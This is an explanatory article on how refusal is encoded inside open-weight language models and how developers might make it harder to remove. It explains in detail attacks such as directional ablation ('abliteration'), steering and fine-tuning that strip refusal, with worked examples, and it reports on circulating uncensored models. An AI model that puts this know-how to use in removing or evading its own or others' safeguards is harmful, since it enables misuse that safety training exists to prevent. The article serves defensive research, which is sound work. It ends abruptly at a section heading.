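# Distributed and non-linear safety representations as a defence against attacks on a language model's internals

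## How refusal is stored in a model and how it can be attacked there

Distributed and non-linear safety representations are ways of encoding refusal inside a language model so that nobody can delete it with one simple operation. Companies that publish chat models train them to decline harmful requests. In many models this training leaves a single, easily measured signal among the numbers the model computes, and anyone who has the model's files can find that signal and remove it. Since 2024 researchers have tried to spread the signal over more of the model, or to disguise it, to make it harder for an attacker to find, remove or counteract. Nearly all of their evidence concerns refusal in open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model because its parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights) are public.

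### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. The list at one layer for one token is an activation. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it on, a step that Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, write as

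h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the activation after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m(l) is the output of a small network that processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. At the last token of a request, attention can draw on the whole request, and researchers usually look there for the signal that separates refusing from answering.

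A list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Saying that a concept is a direction in that space means that activations for texts involving the concept are shifted, on average, along one line, and that the distance along the line shows how strongly the concept is present. A single dot product then measures that strength, by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding the results. Researchers have reported such directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal.

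The usual way to estimate the refusal direction is the difference in means. Run the model on some harmful requests and some harmless ones, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which keeps the direction and has length one. The dot product h·r̂ is then the position of an activation h along that direction, and directional ablation subtracts exactly this part while the model runs:

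h′ = h − (h·r̂)r̂

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose harmful requests have the activation (4,1) and harmless ones (0,1). Then r = (4,0) and r̂ = (1,0). For a harmful request h·r̂ is 4, so ablation subtracts 4 × (1,0) and leaves (0,1). For a harmless request h·r̂ is 0, so the activation stays at (0,1). Later layers can no longer tell the two kinds of request apart using this activation. The second number, which might carry the topic of the request, is unchanged, which is why the model can still write a competent answer. The same arithmetic applies with thousands of dimensions. Removing the component along r̂ gives the two groups identical means, because r is the difference between their original means.

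In real activations, harmless requests can also have a component along the refusal direction. If harmless requests average (2,1) and harmful ones (6,1), with the first coordinate measuring that component, ablation moves both averages to (0,1), where neither group normally lies. Yu and colleagues saw performance degrade significantly in small early experiments when they zeroed the direction. They therefore add back the harmless average's component along it, which moves both averages to (2,1) in the example.

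### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 openly available chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Erasing this direction from the activations suppressed refusal of harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The second result helps rule out the possibility that erasure stopped refusals only by damaging the model in some general way, since such damage would be unlikely to make it refuse harmless requests.

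The same work introduced a permanent version of ablation, in which an attacker edits the weights so that no layer can write along r̂. The edited model behaves as if ablation were always running. Hobbyists call this abliteration, from "ablation" and "obliteration". The attacker needs harmful and harmless requests to estimate the direction, but no gradient-based training or examples of harmful answers.

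Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell after the edit. In the Llama-2 models, Meta's default system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation, which here asks for safe behaviour) restored much of the refusal, but an attacker who runs the model can leave that prompt out. Arditi and colleagues also left open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of intervening on it, and the direction might equally represent harm or danger.

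Attacks that only change the wording of a request also act on the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues ran four well-known prompt attacks and measured how the successful attempts shifted the model's activations. In the three models they tested, the shifts aligned with the reverse of the refusal direction far more closely than chance would predict. When they reset the activations' position along that direction to its average for the original requests, the attacks largely stopped working, with no observed loss in text quality. A defence that protects this signal might therefore also be of some use against ordinary users, who never touch the weights.

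Later work has accepted the causal finding but disputed whether refusal depends on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, still treats the result as the geometric basis for the attacks and defences that followed. The most useful check is *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), which computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, in three models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed clearly from one another, yet adding almost any of them had much the same effect. In Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, adding any of the 11 raised the refusal rate to at least 92% on harmful prompts and at least 93% on harmless ones. Ablating a single direction was also effective, provided the attacker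 estimated it from a mixture of all 11 kinds. This overturned 87% of the refusals of harmful prompts in Qwen, 81% in Gemma 2 and about 70% in Llama 3. A large shared part of refusal in these models could therefore be manipulated with one linear operation, whatever its finer structure.

### Removing, adding and retraining

Someone with a model's weights can attack refusal in three ways, and a defence that stops one may do nothing against the others.

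Removal is the ablation described above, applied either during a run or by editing the weights. It subtracts only the part of each activation that lies along the refusal direction, so it doesn't change the activations of a request that have nothing along that direction.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, and it adds the same vector whatever the request is. Subtracting r from everything brings harmful requests to where harmless ones used to be, but it also drags the harmless ones off to somewhere new. The two-dimensional example shows the difference:

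| | Original position | After removal of r | After subtracting r | After adding r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | (4,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | (8,1) |
| Harmless request | (0,1) | (0,1) | (−4,1) | (4,1) |

In the last column, the model's representation of a harmless request falls where those of harmful requests normally do, and the model refuses the request. Developers can also use steering to add refusal or adjust tone without retraining. They could not do this with a model that resists all steering.

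Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of compliance, changing its weights without the attacker needing to know where refusal is located. Hiding a direction from measurement therefore gives no obvious protection against it. Fine-tuning is also cheap. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, cites work that cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% for under $200.

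### Why filters do not help once the weights are public

A company that serves a closed model from its own machines can add other safeguards to refusal training. It can screen requests and answers, watch accounts for patterns of abuse, and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine such measures so that the failure of one does less damage.

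Publishing a model's weights removes the other layers of protection. A filter is a separate program, so anyone running the model themselves can leave it out. The developer can't see the conversations, close an account or recall the file. The UK AI Security Institute warns that people can strip safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply, and that harmful capabilities can spread irreversibly as a result. Only protection inside the weights comes with the download, and an attacker can work on it offline for as long as they like, with access to every weight.

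The open-weight models exposed to these attacks are also capable. The *International AI Safety Report* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025.

### How widely altered models circulate

NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, counted more than 5,000 abliterated models in September 2026, up from none in 2023. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. The two sources evidently counted differently, but their totals are of the same order of magnitude.

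The fullest survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers models stripped of refusal by any method, including fine-tuning. It found 3,471 originals on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary hardware. Taking down an original therefore achieves little, because the copies are under other accounts and some are on other sites. Production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after a tool that automates the removal appeared in late 2025. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of the repositories, so the small models researchers test their defences on are at least close in size to the ones people most often strip.

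It is harder to establish how people use these models, because developers have no record of local use. 10a Labs classed a quarter of 1,643 applications built on such models as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Michigan Public mentions legitimate uses such as cybersecurity research and police simulations of possible attacks. In a pilot test published in CTC Sentinel, Hadley put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Two were stripped versions from public repositories, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals.

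The attack seems possible even on very large models. The same article cites experiments that removed refusal from Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, but describes removal at this scale as uncertain and often harmful to performance. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of how well its refusals withstand attempts to remove them.

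### Two questions about a defence

The plane used above can show what a developer would have to do to make the refusal signal harder to find, remove or steer. Spreading the signal over more coordinates doesn't help by itself, because the difference in means changes direction to match. Suppose instead that one kind of harmful request sits at (4,1), another at (0,5), and harmless requests at (0,1). The difference in means is now (2,2), and removing it leaves the three groups at (1.5,−1.5), (−2.5,2.5) and (−0.5,0.5), which are still separate. This is a small example of a distributed representation, which an attacker has to remove in several parts to eliminate the behaviour. Or suppose that half the harmful requests sit at (0,3), half at (0,−1), and the harmless ones between them at (0,1). The means coincide, so r is zero and the standard estimate finds nothing, but a model that measures distance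 from the middle can still separate the groups. This is a non-linear representation, in which no single linear measurement can detect the signal.

Both toy defences fail against an attacker who knows how they work. Against the first, the attacker estimates one direction for each kind of harmful request and removes both. Against the second, the attacker ignores the means and deletes the second coordinate, which is where the groups differ. A low attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers) against the standard method may therefore show only that the method targeted the wrong part of the model's representations. An evaluation also has to report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

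## Whether refusal is one direction, several, or not linear at all

If ordinary chat models already stored refusal the way one of these toy defences does, developers could strengthen that structure instead of building a new one. The evidence is mixed, and it is easy to misread because researchers use "distributed" for several arrangements, only some of which make refusal harder to remove.

### Four meanings of "distributed"

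Refusal may be distributed over neurons, the individual units inside a layer. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compared two methods for finding the 1% of neurons that matter most for refusal. In each of four models, the two selections shared only 3 to 6% of their combined neurons, yet editing either one was enough to make the model refuse.

An attacker doesn't have to find each of these neurons, because directional ablation acts on all of them at once. Suppose that harmful requests raise nine coordinates by 1 each. The shift has length √9 = 3, and r̂ has 1/3 in each of those coordinates. The dot product of the shift with r̂ is 9 × 1/3 = 3, so ablation subtracts 3 × 1/3 = 1 from each coordinate, which removes the whole shift. The same happens with 4,000 coordinates, so spreading refusal over many neurons does not by itself protect it from directional ablation.

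When refusal is distributed over several directions, different requests, or different parts of the refusal mechanism, rely on different directions, so no single subtraction can remove them all.

Refusal may also be distributed over layers, with many of them writing it into the residual stream. If they all write along the same direction, an attacker can remove every contribution by ablating that direction at every layer. Spreading refusal over layers helps the defender only if the direction changes between layers, because a direction estimated at one layer then misses what other layers write. Work in 2026 on large open-weight models found refusal spread widely across layers, especially in models with about a trillion parameters.

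Finally, harmfulness and refusal may be represented at different token positions. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the token after it. Some attacks suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful, and a defence might use that remaining signal. Separate positions alone don't stop attackers, though, because they usually ablate at every token.

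### Stable rank and what it leaves out

A three-dimensional example shows how much protection several directions can give. Put the harmless requests at the origin, and let three equally common kinds of harmful request carry refusal signals of length 3 along perpendicular axes:

(3,0,0), (0,3,0), (0,0,3)

Their mean is (1,1,1), so r̂ = (1,1,1)/√3. Each signal has a component of √3 along r̂. Ablation therefore subtracts (1,1,1) from each and leaves

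(2,−1,−1), (−1,2,−1), (−1,−1,2)

Each of these has length √6 ≈ 2.45, which is 82% of the original. An attacker who removes all three axes eliminates the signals entirely. With k perpendicular signals of equal length, removing the mean direction leaves each signal with √(1 − 1/k) of its original length, which is 71% for two kinds of request and 95% for ten.

Stable rank measures how many directions a set of vectors effectively uses. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix M,

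stable rank = ‖M‖F² / ‖M‖₂²

The numerator, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the entries, here 9 + 9 + 9 = 27. The denominator, the square of the largest singular value, is the most any single direction can account for out of that total. Here it is 9, so the stable rank is 3. If all three signals were (3,0,0), one direction would account for all 27 and the stable rank would be 1.

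Stable rank gives little weight to weak signals. For example, three perpendicular signals of lengths 10, 1 and 1 have a stable rank of 102/100 = 1.02, but an attacker would have to remove three directions to erase them all.

A more serious problem is that the length left after ablation need not make the model refuse. Suppose a later layer triggers refusal based on the sum of the three coordinates. Before ablation, the sum is 3 for every harmful request. Afterwards it is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for a harmless request, so the model no longer refuses even though 82% of the length remains. If the later layer uses the largest coordinate instead, that value falls only from 3 to 2, and the model may well keep refusing. We can tell these cases apart only by changing the activations and observing the model's behaviour.

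In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) measured the stable rank of a matrix of activations from OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. Each row was the activation for one harmful request minus the harmless average. With 60 requests, the stable rank was around 1 to 3, so a single direction accounted for between about a third and nearly all of the total squared length. Labunets attributes this concentration to training on refusals that mostly open with the same words. The rows also contain other differences between each request and the average harmless one, such as topic, so these figures may overstate how widely refusal itself is spread.

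### Several directions with much the same effect

Other studies also find a dominant direction with weaker ones alongside it. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that several perpendicular directions predict refusal besides the main one, and that safety training changes activations along only a few directions. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found multi-dimensional refusal signals in Qwen 3, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. According to *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), refusals of harmful requests, which are the ones a developer wants to protect, take up fewer dimensions than mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

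Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, went beyond prediction. They did not average activations. They used optimisation to search for directions that controlled refusal when removed or added, while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

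λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which the vectors b are perpendicular and no λ is negative (nor are all of them zero). In two dimensions this is the quarter of the plane between two axes. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The larger Qwen models supported more dimensions. The weakest directions sampled from a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew, however, so five is closer to a ceiling than to a typical figure.

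The extra dimensions of a five-dimensional cone give an attacker more directions to choose from, because each direction is supposed to suppress refusal by itself. In the three-axis example, by contrast, the attacker has to remove every axis.

Removing one direction can be enough to disable refusal even if other refusal directions are perpendicular to it. The ablation leaves the perpendicular components unchanged at the layer where it happens, but later layers compute their updates from the whole activation, so those components can change there. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers.

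They therefore set a stricter test based on cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one. It is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions pass the test if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to passing and still suppressed refusal far better than random ones, though those found later in the search were weaker. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing more of them together raised the attack success rate, as a partly distributed mechanism would. Changing the wording of a request could also reach one of these directions, so that direction is not just a feature of activations that no text produces. The search used the same target answers for every direction, which may have kept it from finding fully separate mechanisms.

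Joad and colleagues found a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, and they show that different directions can still share an effect. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Estimates of the same category's direction from different samples of requests had a similarity of about 0.95 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories. The directions for refusals on grounds of safety or content policy also grouped apart from those for responses to unclear or impossible requests.

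Directions with these similarities use less of the space than their number suggests. If all 11 were the same length and every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, their stable rank would be 11/6, or about 1.8. Removing one category's direction would leave 87% of the length of each of the others, while removing the average of all 11 would leave 67% of each. The ablation results follow the same order. In Gemma 2, ablating a direction estimated from a single category overturned at most about 14% of refusals across the mixed test set, compared with the 81% noted earlier for the mixture. The 81% is much higher than it would be if refusal weakened in proportion to length, which suggests that later layers rely mainly on the part that the categories share, like the layer in the example that adds up the coordinates.

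Adding each direction had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, but the content of the refusals differed. In Gemma 2, adding the direction from requests that treat the model as a person made it cite its limits as an AI in all the refusals sampled. With the direction from incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of refusals. Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. At each of three layers in Gemma 2, about 5% of the features ranked among the strongest indicators of refusal in all 11 categories. Each category's direction would then be its own mixture of these shared features and some specialised ones. The activations came from the token just before the answer, so the shared features may reflect a readiness to refuse more than the way the model recognised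 each kind of problem.

Refusal may not depend on a single direction in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and found no single direction whose removal stopped refusals while leaving the text coherent.

### A direction with a reference point

Some disputes over whether refusal is "linear" concern only where to put zero. A strictly linear measure assumes that an activation of all zeros means no refusal. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that this assumption has no justification, since typical activations lie far from the origin. An affine function adds a constant to a linear one, and they use it to measure refusal from a reference point h₀, the average activation for harmless requests:

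α = (h − h₀)·r / (r·r)

In the earlier example with averages of (2,1) for harmless requests and (6,1) for harmful ones, α is 0 for the harmless average and 1 for the harmful one. Ordinary ablation sets α to −0.5 for both. The affine edit sets α to a chosen value for every request. Setting it to 0 gives the correction Yu and colleagues adopted, and setting it to 1 moves both groups to the harmful average.

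Marshall and colleagues tested the affine edit on ten models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and found that it controlled refusal more consistently than adding a vector. In a model based on RWKV, a recurrent design without standard attention, ordinary ablation produced nonsense, while the affine edit produced coherent text. Control was still imperfect, perhaps because the estimate of the direction was flawed or because linear methods can't erase refusal completely, and the experiments did not settle which.

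A reference point gives a developer nowhere to hide the signal. The attacker has already calculated the harmless average in order to estimate r.

### Signals that a linear measurement misses

In a non-linear representation, the activations for harmful requests could lie at (2,0) and (−2,0), for example, and those for harmless requests at (0,2) and (0,−2). Both groups have a mean of (0,0), so the difference in means is zero. No straight line has both harmful points on one side and both harmless points on the other. But x² − y² separates the groups, because it equals 4 for harmful requests and −4 for harmless ones. A model can compute something close to this because the small networks inside its layers are non-linear.

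Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess at telling two groups apart if, and only if, the groups have the same mean. A linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so groups with the same mean get the same average output. With a convex loss, the kind of error measure normally used to train linear classifiers, outputs that vary around an average cannot score better than the average itself. A developer who wants to defeat linear measurement at a given layer therefore has to make the two groups' means equal there.

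The guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) restates the theorem and notes that, even with equal means, a linear score can still help rank members of one group above members of the other. The guarantee also applies to convex loss, not to the number of correct answers. In the four-point example, a rule that labels everything to the right of x = 1 as harmful classifies three of the four points correctly.

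A non-linear signal does not require a non-linear attack either. As with the earlier toy defence, ordinary ablation works once the attacker knows where the groups differ, but here it has to remove both axes. Removing only the x-axis leaves the harmful requests at (0,0) and the harmless ones at (0,±2), which a model can still tell apart.

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, argue that real refusal is non-linear. They examined six models from the Llama, Qwen and Bloom families, with 0.3 to 3.2 billion parameters, and compressed the activations for harmful and harmless requests into a few dimensions. They used principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, and t-SNE and UMAP, non-linear methods that try to keep neighbouring points together. They then scored the separation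 between the two groups by comparing distances within each group with distances between them, where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation.

| Method | Best score for each model, range over six models |
|---|---|
| PCA | −0.40 to −0.51 |
| t-SNE | −0.60 to −0.73 |
| UMAP | −0.65 to −0.89 |

The non-linear methods gave clearer separation in every model, but this is weak evidence that refusal itself is non-linear. PCA keeps the directions of largest variation, which may have nothing to do with harm, so it could discard a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests well. Methods that preserve neighbourhoods tend to produce compact clusters even when a straight line would have separated the original points. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so some of the separation may reflect differences in wording. Hildebrandt and colleagues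 did not test whether changing the activations stopped the models from refusing.

Their results support the narrower claim that the pattern varies between model families. With PCA, the groups were most distinct in early layers in Qwen and in early to middle layers in Bloom, while in Llama they grew more distinct in deeper layers. Some harmful requests also formed their own clusters.

Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal in 13 models by removing the difference in means, which could not have worked if refusal relied only on a pattern like the four points. Refusal in those models must therefore have a large linear part, though it may also have a non-linear one.

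### What the final layer rules out

A developer could try to make refusal entirely non-linear, but the way a model chooses words sets a limit. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. In the notation of Labunets, the scores are

o = Wᵀh(L) + b

where h(L) is the activation after the last layer, each column of W is the vector for one token, and b holds constants. Each score is therefore an affine function of the final activation. Suppose that a model begins every refusal with "Sorry" and every answer with "Sure". The difference between the two scores is

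(w_sorry − w_sure)·h(L) + constant

At the final layer, a linear measurement can show whether the model will refuse or answer. The score for refusing minus the score for answering must be positive whenever the model refuses and negative whenever it answers. Its average is therefore positive for refused requests and negative for answered ones, so the two groups cannot have the same mean activation. Most models also rescale the activation just before computing the scores, but in models without added constants this doesn't change which score is higher.

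The argument holds strictly for a choice between two words but is weaker for refusal in general. Suppose a model can open a refusal with "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" and an answer with "Sure" or "Here". Let the vectors for these words be (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), with no constants. A harmful request at (2,0) gives scores of 2, −2, 0 and 0, so "Sorry" scores highest. A harmful request at (−2,0) leads to "Unfortunately", and harmless requests at (0,2) and (0,−2) lead to "Sure" and "Here". The harmful and harmless requests have the same mean, so the four-point example works even at the final layer. An attacker could get around this by grouping requests by the first word of the model's reply, since the means for "Sorry" and "Sure" still differ. In ordinary models, refusals tend to begin in only a few ways, which leaves little room for such an arrangement.

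The constraint applies only to the final activation, at positions where the model is choosing a word of its answer. It does not apply to earlier layers or to the tokens of the request itself. The last layer could compute x² − y² and write the result into a new coordinate, which would be 4 for harmful requests and −4 for harmless ones. The difference in means along that coordinate would go from 0 to 8 in that layer. The signal could therefore stay non-linear through every layer but the last.

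Exposure that late in the network may not help an attacker much. Marshall and colleagues found that their edits worked best around the middle layers, and that editing a poorly chosen layer either had no effect or produced nonsense. So a developer is free to disguise the signal in the layers where linear attacks have worked best.

There is some evidence that models already represent refusal non-linearly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (Kim, 2026) found that changing a non-linear feature could suppress refusal in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, mainly in the middle layers and less in the late ones. Such findings need caution because, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed, a sufficiently complex non-linear map can match almost any proposed mechanism to a network, even a network that cannot do the task. However, Kim's procedure was largely ineffective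 in early layers, where a map able to fit anything should also have worked. This supports the view that the feature in the middle layers is real.

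## Why ordinary refusal training concentrates the signal, and what varied refusals change

Labunets argues that training on refusals that mostly open with the same few words helps create the single direction that attackers remove. If so, a developer could weaken the attack by varying the wording of those refusals, without changing the model's design or training method.

### How one refusal moves an activation

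Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text it should have written. For the first token of a refusal, the loss is

ℓ = −log p(r)

where r is the correct token and p(r) is the probability the model gave it. The loss is zero if the model was certain of r, and it grows as p(r) falls.

The model gets its probabilities by exponentiating each token's score and dividing by the total, so the loss equals −o_r + log Σ exp(o_k), where o_k is the score of token k. Since each score is an affine function of the final activation h, differentiating with respect to h gives

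g = −w_r + Wp

Here w_r is the vector for the correct token, and Wp is the average of all the token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The gradient g points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so to lower the loss the activation has to move the opposite way, along w_r − Wp. This moves it towards the vector for the correct token and away from the vectors for the tokens the model currently gives high probability.

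Suppose the vectors for "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "Sure" are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Before refusal training, the model gives these words probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 after one harmful request, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 after another. If the training data answers both requests with "Sorry", the two activations should move along

(1,0,0) − (0.1,0.1,0.8) = (0.9,−0.1,−0.8)

(1,0,0) − (0.2,0.2,0.6) = (0.8,−0.2,−0.6)

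These movements have a cosine similarity of 0.99, even if one request concerns explosives and the other fraud. If the refusal to the second request in the data starts with "Unfortunately" instead, that request's movement becomes (−0.2, 0.8, −0.6) and the similarity drops to 0.18. The remaining similarity comes from both activations moving away from "Sure".

Training, however, moves an activation only indirectly, by changing the weights. For a small step of size η, Labunets approximates the movement as −ηJJᵀg, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and J describes how the activation responds to each weight. Multiplying by JJᵀ can change the gradient's direction and size, so how much of the shared direction survives has to be measured.

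### Why the commonest opening matters most

To measure how varied a set of refusals is, Labunets builds a matrix E with one row per training example and one column per token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of the correct first token and zeros elsewhere. The squared singular values of this matrix are simply the number of times each token opens a refusal. They add up to the number of examples N, so the stable rank (the number of directions the rows effectively use) is

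stable rank of E = N / (largest count) = 1 / (largest first-token frequency)

| Openings in the training data | Largest frequency | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One opening | 1 | 1 |
| Four, equally common | 1/4 | 4 |
| Three, in a 50/25/25 split | 1/2 | 2 |
| One at 50% and fifty at 1% each | 1/2 | 2 |

The last row has 51 openings but scores no better than the row above it, because the score depends only on the most common opening. Adding a few unusual refusals to a data set dominated by "I'm sorry" therefore changes little. Rewriting "I'm sorry" as "I cannot" may not help either, since both can begin with the token "I".

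Real refusals can be very repetitive. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals of harmful requests opened with "I'm sorry, but I" when the model always chose its most likely next token. Training data with the same mix would have a stable rank of at most 91/87, or about 1.05.

Varying the openings has less effect on the gradients than on E, because the gradients also contain Wp. Suppose the model predicts "Sure" with certainty after every harmful request, the training data uses k equally common openings, and the token vectors are all perpendicular and have length one. The stable rank of the gradients is then 2k/(k + 1), which is 1 for one opening, 1.6 for four and about 1.9 for sixteen, but never reaches 2. However many openings the developer uses, every example pushes the model away from "Sure", and that shared push could form a direction for an attacker to remove.

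Labunets observed a similar levelling-off in OLMo-2 1B. Labunets took 80 harmful requests that the model normally refuses with a sentence starting with "I" and paired them with refusals drawn from pools of 1 to 16 openings. The stable rank of the last-layer gradients rose with the number of openings but soon flattened, because the model was not trained and its predictions stayed the same throughout.

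Attackers mostly work in the middle layers, so the extra variety helps only if it reaches those layers. The gradient reaches them by passing back through the later layers, each of which multiplies it by a matrix. Labunets proves that if a layer applies the same invertible matrix to every example, the stable rank can change by at most a factor of κ² in either direction, where κ is the ratio of the most to the least that the matrix stretches any vector. This guarantee is weak in practice. With κ = 2 the factor is 4 per layer, which compounds to more than 65,000 over eight layers, and in a real model the matrix also differs from one request to the next. The measurements are more informative, with the stable rank of the gradients rising by a factor of 1.9 to 2.5 between the last layer and a middle one in all nine settings.

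### Tests on a one-billion-parameter model

If refusal training creates the refusal direction, a single training step on a refusal should move activations along it. Labunets tested this in OLMo-2 1B on seven collections of requests. For each request, he took one tiny training step, recorded how the activation changed and undid the step. In a middle layer, steps towards the model's own refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers moved them the opposite way.

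Steps towards random English words produced the same movement. Random words have nothing to do with complying, so the movement probably comes from the Wp term, which pushes the activation away from the refusal the model was about to write. That fits the idea that the refusal direction is closely tied to the opening of the reply. The match was only partial, though, as the main axis of the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. In the middle layer, the remaining axes depended more on the collection of requests than on whether the target was a refusal.

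The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of its OLMo model from successive stages of training. Before chat training, the base version rarely refused, and ablation made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, it refused nearly all of 60 harmful requests and had a working refusal direction. Later stages trained it on preferences between answers and then on rewards for correct ones. The direction stayed almost the same, but ablating it removed many more refusals than it had after supervised fine-tuning.

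Stable rank can't explain why the later versions were more vulnerable than the fine-tuned one, because the stable rank of their activations was similar. The derivation also covers only supervised fine-tuning. Since the versions differ in their data, objectives and length of training, the comparison can't isolate what caused the change.

Another test compared nine sets of 80 harmful requests, all of which the model refused. In the source data, the refusals paired with each set began with between 1 and 16 different tokens. In sets with more varied openings, activations in the middle and late layers had a higher stable rank, and ablation led to fewer harmful answers, though it reduced refusals almost as much as in the other sets. But the same model was used throughout, and its own refusals were far less varied than those in the data. Requests that receive unusual refusals may also cover a wider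 range of topics, which would spread out the activations however the refusals were worded.

The fine-tuning experiment deals with this problem by keeping the requests fixed. Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 equally common openings. Labunets compared the earliest version of each copy that refused at least 60% of the questions, because a copy that refused more often would have more refusals to lose. Copies trained with more openings had a higher stable rank and lost fewer refusals to ablation.

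Labunets also tracked the effect of ablation during training for two of the copies. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points (22 of 40 questions) in the copy with 8 openings, and by at most 37.5 points (15 of 40) in the copy with 16. In both copies the effect was largest early in training and then shrank, so the amount of refusal training may matter as well as its variety.

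These are small differences in one small model. The attacker had the advantage of estimating the direction from the same questions used to test it, but could remove only one direction. The copies also learned to refuse harmless questions, so the experiment can't show whether varied refusals help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Labunets considers varied wording unlikely to be a complete defence.

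### How fixed openings affect harmless requests

Varied refusals may also reduce over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a mix of 256 harmful requests, paired with safe responses, and 1,024 ordinary instructions. They then asked the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. The shares below are for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of such questions.

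| Training response to harmful requests | Dangerous-sounding harmless questions answered |
|---|---|
| Standard refusal, then a reason | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then a reason | 44% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals, then a reason | 55% |
| Reason only | 71% |

All four versions complied with 2% of one set of harmful requests. On a second set, the version trained on reasons alone complied with 6%, compared with 2% for those trained on explicit refusals, so removing the refusal may have made the model slightly less safe.

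The second row is the most relevant to the argument about repetition, because "Thank you for asking!" contains no hint of refusal, yet placing it before every reason did almost as much harm as the standard refusal. A fixed opening is apparently easy for the model to associate with superficial features of a request. Kim and Kim tested this by adding the refusal statement only when the request contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%, whereas it still answered between 88% and 90% of them when other words were used.

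They also found that models trained with the standard refusal predicted their first token with more certainty on harmful and dangerous-sounding requests, as expected if the opening had become automatic. Their results support varying the wording to benefit ordinary users, but they did not try to ablate refusal, so the results don't show whether varied wording makes it harder to remove.

### Refusals that begin with an explanation

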